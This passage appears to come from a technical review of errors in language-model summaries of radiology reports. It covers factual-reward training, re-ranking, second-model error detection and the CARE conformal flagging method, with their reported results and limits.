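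Other models have shown the same tendency when writing impressions. *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, the newest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Chinese CT, PET-CT and ultrasound reports. Two surgeons and a radiologist found the impressions generally complete and correct, but too long and unlike a radiologist's writing. Adding one or three example reports to the prompt made them more concise. The independent radiologists in the Florida study likewise found GPT-4.1's long impressions the most complete but preferred them least often.

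In the GPT-4 study by Van Veen and colleagues, radiologists found the model's radiology impressions more complete than the experts'. Extra length cannot explain this, since the model's impressions averaged 47 tokens and the experts' 44. The examples in the prompt probably helped keep the lengths similar, because they showed GPT-4 how long an impression should be.

Extra length also creates more chances for error, as the calculation for ten-sentence impressions shows. It can also make a serious finding easier to miss. A pneumothorax in the ninth sentence counts as present in every omission rate in this section, but a doctor who skims the first few lines may not see it. To detect this problem, researchers would have to record where each urgent finding appears, or limit the length of the impression and count what the model then omits.

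## Can training or automatic checking reduce these errors?

Training and automatic checking can both reduce these errors, but neither eliminates them. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues trained a system to get common observations right, and radiologists judged its impressions more accurate than before. Automatic checks can find most errors in a finished impression, but they also flag many correct sentences. The best results for these checks depend largely on labels from a language model rather than a radiologist.

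### Training that rewards correct facts

In ordinary training, a system learns to predict each word of the reference impression from the words before it. Training treats a word that reverses the meaning, such as "no", the same as one that hardly matters. The system also gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because during training it always continues from the radiologist's words, whereas in use it continues from its own.

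Zhang and colleagues started with their 2018 system, trained in this way, and then trained it further on whole impressions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system writes text, receives a score for it and adjusts to make high-scoring text more likely. For each training report, the procedure was:

1. The system writes one impression by choosing the most probable word at each step, and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities.
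2. A program scores both against the reference impression, using ROUGE-L for shared words and the CheXpert labeller for the share of observations on which the two texts agree.
3. If the random impression scores higher than the most probable one, training makes its words more likely. If it scores lower, training makes them less likely.

For a score *r*, the system minimises this loss:

L = −(*r*(*y*ˢ) − *r*(*y*ᵍ)) × log P(*y*ˢ | *x*)

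Here *y*ˢ is the random impression, *y*ᵍ is the one built from the most probable words, and P(*y*ˢ | *x*) is the probability the system gives *y*ˢ for the source *x*. The term *r*(*y*ᵍ) is called a self-critical baseline because the random impression is compared with the system's own current output. Without it, almost every impression would have a positive score, and training would make both good and bad ones more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that the baseline made training more stable.

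In the made-up report from the first section, suppose the most probable impression leaves out the pneumothorax and the random one matches the reference. Across all 14 labels, the impression with the omission scores 13/14 for facts and the random one scores 1, so training favours the random one. If the random impression mentioned the pneumothorax but also invented pneumonia, each impression would have one wrong label, and the equal factual scores would not change the system. ROUGE-L would still be higher for the version with pneumonia, at 0.95 against 0.71. Neither score reflects which error is more dangerous.

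The complete loss adds three parts, each with its own weight λ between 0 and 1:

L = λ₁L(ROUGE-L) + λ₂L(facts) + λ₃L(words)

The last part is the ordinary word-by-word loss. It keeps the text readable, which training on scores alone can damage.

| Training | ROUGE-L, Stanford | Factual F1, Stanford | ROUGE-L, Rhode Island | Factual F1, Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
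| With ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| With factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| With both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

Rewarding both word overlap and factual correctness raised factual F1 at Stanford by 8.6 points. Rewarding word overlap alone raised it by 7.3, so most of the gain seems to come from scoring whole impressions, whether for words or for facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training encourages generic sentences. With both rewards, the share of outputs containing "no significant interval change" fell from 34% to 24%. The system trained with both rewards also correctly handled the two reports described earlier, in which the baseline had missed worsening edema and reported lung disease that had already cleared.

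The same labeller supplied both the factual reward and the factual F1, so a system could raise its F1 by learning to use phrases that the labeller misclassifies in its favour. This cannot explain the gain from the ROUGE-L reward, which did not use the labels.

The gains varied by observation. At Stanford, F1 rose from 69.5 to 82.9 for pneumothorax and from 58.4 to 70.9 for edema, but barely changed for pneumonia (46.7 to 46.8). When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training from a different start, the overall gain stayed about the same, but the gains for individual observations could change substantially. A hospital that retrained the system therefore could not count on the same improvement for pneumothorax.

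Two radiologists ranked impressions for 50 Stanford reports without knowing where each impression came from. Impressions from the version trained with both rewards were more correct and complete than the baseline's in 31% of comparisons and less so in 14%, but they were less fluent in 33% and more fluent in 7%. Compared with the original radiologist's impressions, they were more correct in 23% and less correct in 28%, with the rest tied. Fifty reports are too few to show whether the system matched radiologists on rare but dangerous errors.

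The factual reward has the same gaps as the labels it is based on, so a system's factual score does not fall when it names the wrong side or leaves out a fracture. The reward also assumes that the reference is correct, so a system can score higher by inventing a diagnosis that the radiologist gave only in the impression.

### More overlap without clearer facts

A system from 2025 shows that large gains in overlap can leave the factual benefit unclear. Naznin, Faruq and colleagues (2025), in *CSTRL*, first trained a small T5 model to restore important sentences that they had hidden from reports. They then trained it to write impressions, with a penalty for losing what it had learned:

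Penalty = ½ × (sum of *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² over all parameters *i*)

θᵢ* is the value of a parameter after the first stage, θᵢ is its current value, and *F*ᵢ measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. Important parameters are therefore costly to change. On a combined test set from MIMIC-CXR and the Indiana collection, the full method raised ROUGE-L from 54.2 to 56.5. The hidden-sentence stage without the penalty made almost no difference.

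Naznin and colleagues measured factual consistency with SummaC, which estimates whether a source text supports a summary. On one version of this score, the model got 0.341 with one training method and 0.375 with the other, while the radiologists' impressions got 0.361. On another version, all three results were between 0.064 and 0.068. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which training method came closer to the radiologists' score. When radiologists' impressions score no better than a model's, the score may not be a useful measure of accuracy in these reports.

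Word overlap and factual accuracy were only loosely connected in the human ratings. Five radiology researchers and radiologists rated 50 samples from the full model and from a much smaller copy. The copy's ROUGE-1 was 8.3 points lower on the test set, but its average rating for factual correctness was only slightly lower (4.29 out of 5, against 4.39). The raters did not compare either model with another team's system or with the original impressions, so the study does not establish that the new training reduced errors.

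### Choosing the most accurate candidate

Developers can also improve accuracy after training by having a system write several impressions and choose among them, a method called re-ranking. IBM's entry in the 2021 competition used it. According to Ben Abacha and colleagues, a separate model predicted from the findings section which diseases were present, and the system then preferred impressions whose observations fitted that prediction.

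Unlike the reward of Zhang and colleagues, re-ranking directly helps with a new patient, who has no reference impression yet. But it can only choose from the impressions the system has written, so if every candidate omits the pneumothorax, the chosen one will too. The predictor may also wrongly reject the only correct candidate.

Mahajan and colleagues designed IBM's re-ranking step to improve factual correctness, but the competition scores do not show how much it helped. IBM's CheXbert score on the full test was 0.6774, and Optum scored 0.6773 with a fine-tuned BART model. The two systems differed in other ways, so re-ranking may still have improved IBM's result. A fair test would use the same candidate summaries with and without re-ranking.

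### Asking a second model to correct or detect errors

A language model can also revise a finished impression. Zeng and colleagues tried this in the 2024 experiment mentioned earlier, in which adding example reports to the prompt had led Llama 3 70B to make more factual errors. According to Zhou and colleagues, revision could correct errors about whether a finding was present but had little effect on errors about how a finding had changed.

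Errors about whether a finding has changed can matter as much as errors about whether it is present. A doctor may leave an unchanged effusion alone but look urgently for the cause of a new one. Errors about change may also be harder to correct because the evidence can be spread across the findings section. For example, one sentence may describe an effusion while another compares the whole chest with an earlier image. A reviser that looks only for the word "effusion" would find support for the summary whether it called the effusion new or unchanged.

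Revision requires the second model to detect the error, and Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues tested this ability separately. A radiologist and a radiologist in training made four copies of each of 256 reports from a German hospital and planted one error in each copy. The team gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B a standard prompt with no examples. GPT-4.1 reported an error in 66.5% of the 1,024 copies, and Llama in 54.0%. The models also had to name the type of error. GPT-4.1 both reported an error and named its type correctly in only 48.2% of the copies, and Llama in 36.0%.

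The table shows how often the models reported an error in the 48 X-ray reports, half of which were for chest X-rays. The examples come from the whole study.

| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A brain lesion moves from right to left | 79% | 60% |
| Impossible finding | Ordinary calcifications become "metal calcifications" | 48% | 40% |
| Contradiction | A stable cancer becomes "progressive" | 75% | 67% |
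| Unsuitable advice | An urgent CT scan after normal findings | 85% | 73% |

Contradictions are the errors most relevant to summarising, since they include impressions that conflict with the findings. GPT-4.1 missed a quarter of them in X-ray reports. Every copy contained an error, so these percentages do not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged every report would have scored 100%. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt or a newer model might improve the results.

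Some of these errors may be impossible to detect from the report alone. If a report names a lesion's side only once and someone changes it, the text can remain consistent. Checking a generated impression is easier, because a program can compare each statement with the findings section.

### Flags with a limit on missed errors

A hospital that uses such a program has to decide how doubtful a sentence must be before the program flags it for the doctor. Flagging more sentences lets fewer errors through but takes more of the doctor's time. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose this threshold so that missed errors stay below a set limit. It flags summary sentences that the source may not support and shows the doctor source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary, without rewriting the summary itself.

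Bedi and colleagues tested it on five kinds of medical and scientific text, including 500 MIMIC-CXR reports. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the findings section of each report, and GPT-5 labelled every sentence, using the reference impression as a guide to what was important. By these labels, 6.6% of summary sentences were unsupported and 9.3% of source sentences were important omissions. Each report had about eight source sentences and five summary sentences, so these rates mean roughly one unsupported sentence for every three reports and three important omissions for every four reports.

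The omission rate looks low partly because it is calculated over all source sentences, most of which do not belong in an impression. In 15 reports that clinicians later checked, GPT-5 had marked 47 of 120 source sentences as important. If that proportion held for all 500 reports, the summaries left out nearly a quarter of the important sentences, even though they were longer than the average MIMIC-CXR impression of about two sentences.

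A new patient's report has no reference impression, so GPT-5 cannot label it in the same way. Instead, the cheaper GPT-5-mini scores each sentence without one. It checks whether the source supports each summary sentence, and whether each source sentence is important and already in the summary. It answers each question five times, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no, and CARE averages the answers.

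#### Unsupported sentences

CARE flags a summary sentence if its support score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, it uses a group of labelled reports, called calibration reports, and counts a report as a failure if at least one unsupported sentence has no flag. With *n* calibration reports and *k* failures, CARE chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

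Here α is the highest acceptable failure rate, which Bedi and colleagues set at 15%. They used 350 MIMIC-CXR reports for calibration, so the rule requires *k* + 1 to be no more than 0.15 × 351, or 52.65. This means at most 51 of the 350 reports may contain an unflagged invention.

The extra 1 is the next report, which is counted as a failure in advance. If that report comes from the same population as the other 350, each of the 351 was equally likely to be the new one. Its expected failure rate is therefore no higher than the group's average, which the rule keeps below 15%. This method is called conformal risk control.

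#### Omissions

For omissions, CARE needs two thresholds, because it should show a source sentence only if that sentence seems both important and missing from the summary. The loss for each report is the share of important omissions that CARE fails to show, or zero if there are none.

There are 441 possible pairs of thresholds. If Bedi and colleagues tested every pair at the usual 5% level and chose the best, some bad pairs could pass by luck. If all 441 were slightly too risky, about 22 might pass. CARE avoids this by testing the pairs in an order fixed in advance, starting with those that show the most sentences, and stopping at the first pair that fails. The chance of accepting any bad pair is at most 5%, because the first bad pair in the order would have to pass. CARE then uses the accepted pair that shows the fewest sentences.

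The method has to test both thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an untested threshold for missing content, the average loss on MIMIC-CXR rose to 18.8%, above the 15% limit.

### Results on chest X-ray reports

Bedi and colleagues randomly split the 500 reports 100 times, each time calibrating CARE on 350 and testing it on the other 150. The table shows the averages.

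| | Unsupported summary sentences | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked per report | 1.2 (24.4%) | 2.1 (26.4%) |
| Errors caught | 82.9% | 90.4% |
| Average loss (limit 15%) | 5.7% | 2.0% |

In 5.7% of reports, at least one unsupported sentence had no flag, and this share is the loss for unsupported sentences. The loss for omissions is the average share of a report's important omissions that CARE failed to show.

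CARE flagged about 24 out of 100 summary sentences, but only five or six of those were unsupported. About a third of the source sentences it showed were important omissions. This many false alarms may be acceptable for a short report, where the doctor has to check only about three sentences. Withholding doubtful summaries entirely would have rejected 28.7% or 68.1% of all summaries, depending on the rule.

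On these reports, calibration itself made little difference. A fixed threshold of 0.5 for unsupported sentences gave the same loss and flagged the same share. For omissions, fixed thresholds of 0.5 gave a loss of 2.3% and showed slightly fewer sentences. But a fixed threshold exceeded the limit for unsupported sentences in summaries of doctor–patient conversations (18.3%) and hospital stays (16.7%). Calibration is useful because a hospital cannot know in advance whether a fixed threshold will work on its own reports.

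CARE showed about as many source sentences with 50 calibration reports as with 350, so a hospital could have its own radiologists label 50 reports instead of relying on GPT-5. Running CARE cost about a third of a cent per report.

### Limits of the guarantee

A 15% limit allows a higher miss rate among reports that contain errors, because reports without errors count as successes and lower the average. If only a quarter of reports had an important omission, CARE could miss 60% of the omissions in those reports and still average 15%. One of the simpler methods in the study met the limit on MIMIC-CXR while catching only 74.9% of omissions. Bedi and colleagues call 15% a moderate example and do not recommend it as a clinical standard.

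The guarantee also holds only on average, so it does not apply to individual patients or rare diseases. A missed pneumothorax counts the same as any other omission. The formulas could give dangerous errors more weight, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically tested weights to use.

It also requires the new reports to resemble the calibration reports. All 500 chest X-ray reports came from the same Boston hospital, and scores in both competitions dropped on Stanford reports, which shows how much another hospital's reports can differ. Changing the summarising model matters too. On conversations and hospital stays, CARE flagged about 14% of Llama's sentences but 37% to 62% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Bedi and colleagues did not test these models on radiology reports.

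The labels may be the weakest point. Two clinicians checked GPT-5's labels on 15 of the radiology reports, whose summaries contained 79 sentences. GPT-5 had marked four sentences as unsupported, while one clinician marked three and the other marked two. Each clinician agreed with GPT-5 on only one sentence, but they agreed with each other on two. GPT-5 and the clinicians each found four important omissions, and GPT-5 shared two of its four with each clinician. CARE flagged every sentence that either clinician considered unsupported, which is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to confirm the 6.6% and 9.3% error rates.

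GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also make the same mistakes because they are from the same family. If GPT-5 labels an invented finding as supported and GPT-5-mini gives it a high score, CARE will neither flag it nor count it as a failure. Bedi and colleagues simulated this by removing labels from the unsupported sentences that GPT-5-mini was most likely to accept. The loss on MIMIC-CXR rose from 5.7% to 11.8%, still below the limit. When they removed half of all labels at random, the loss rose to 25.8%.

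Even accurate flags help only if clinicians act on them. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed summaries of conversations and hospital stays, but not of radiology reports. They completed 75 reviews, about half of them with flags from an earlier version of CARE. Without flags, they noticed 50.4% of the important omissions. With flags, the clinicians and CARE together found 79.0%, in about the same time. The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician didn't respond to it. The clinicians themselves marked 60.3% when they had flags, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance.

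The edited summaries showed no clear benefit from the flags. According to GPT-5's labels, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. When flags were available, the clinicians corrected or removed 51% of the unsupported sentences that were flagged and 58% of those that were not.
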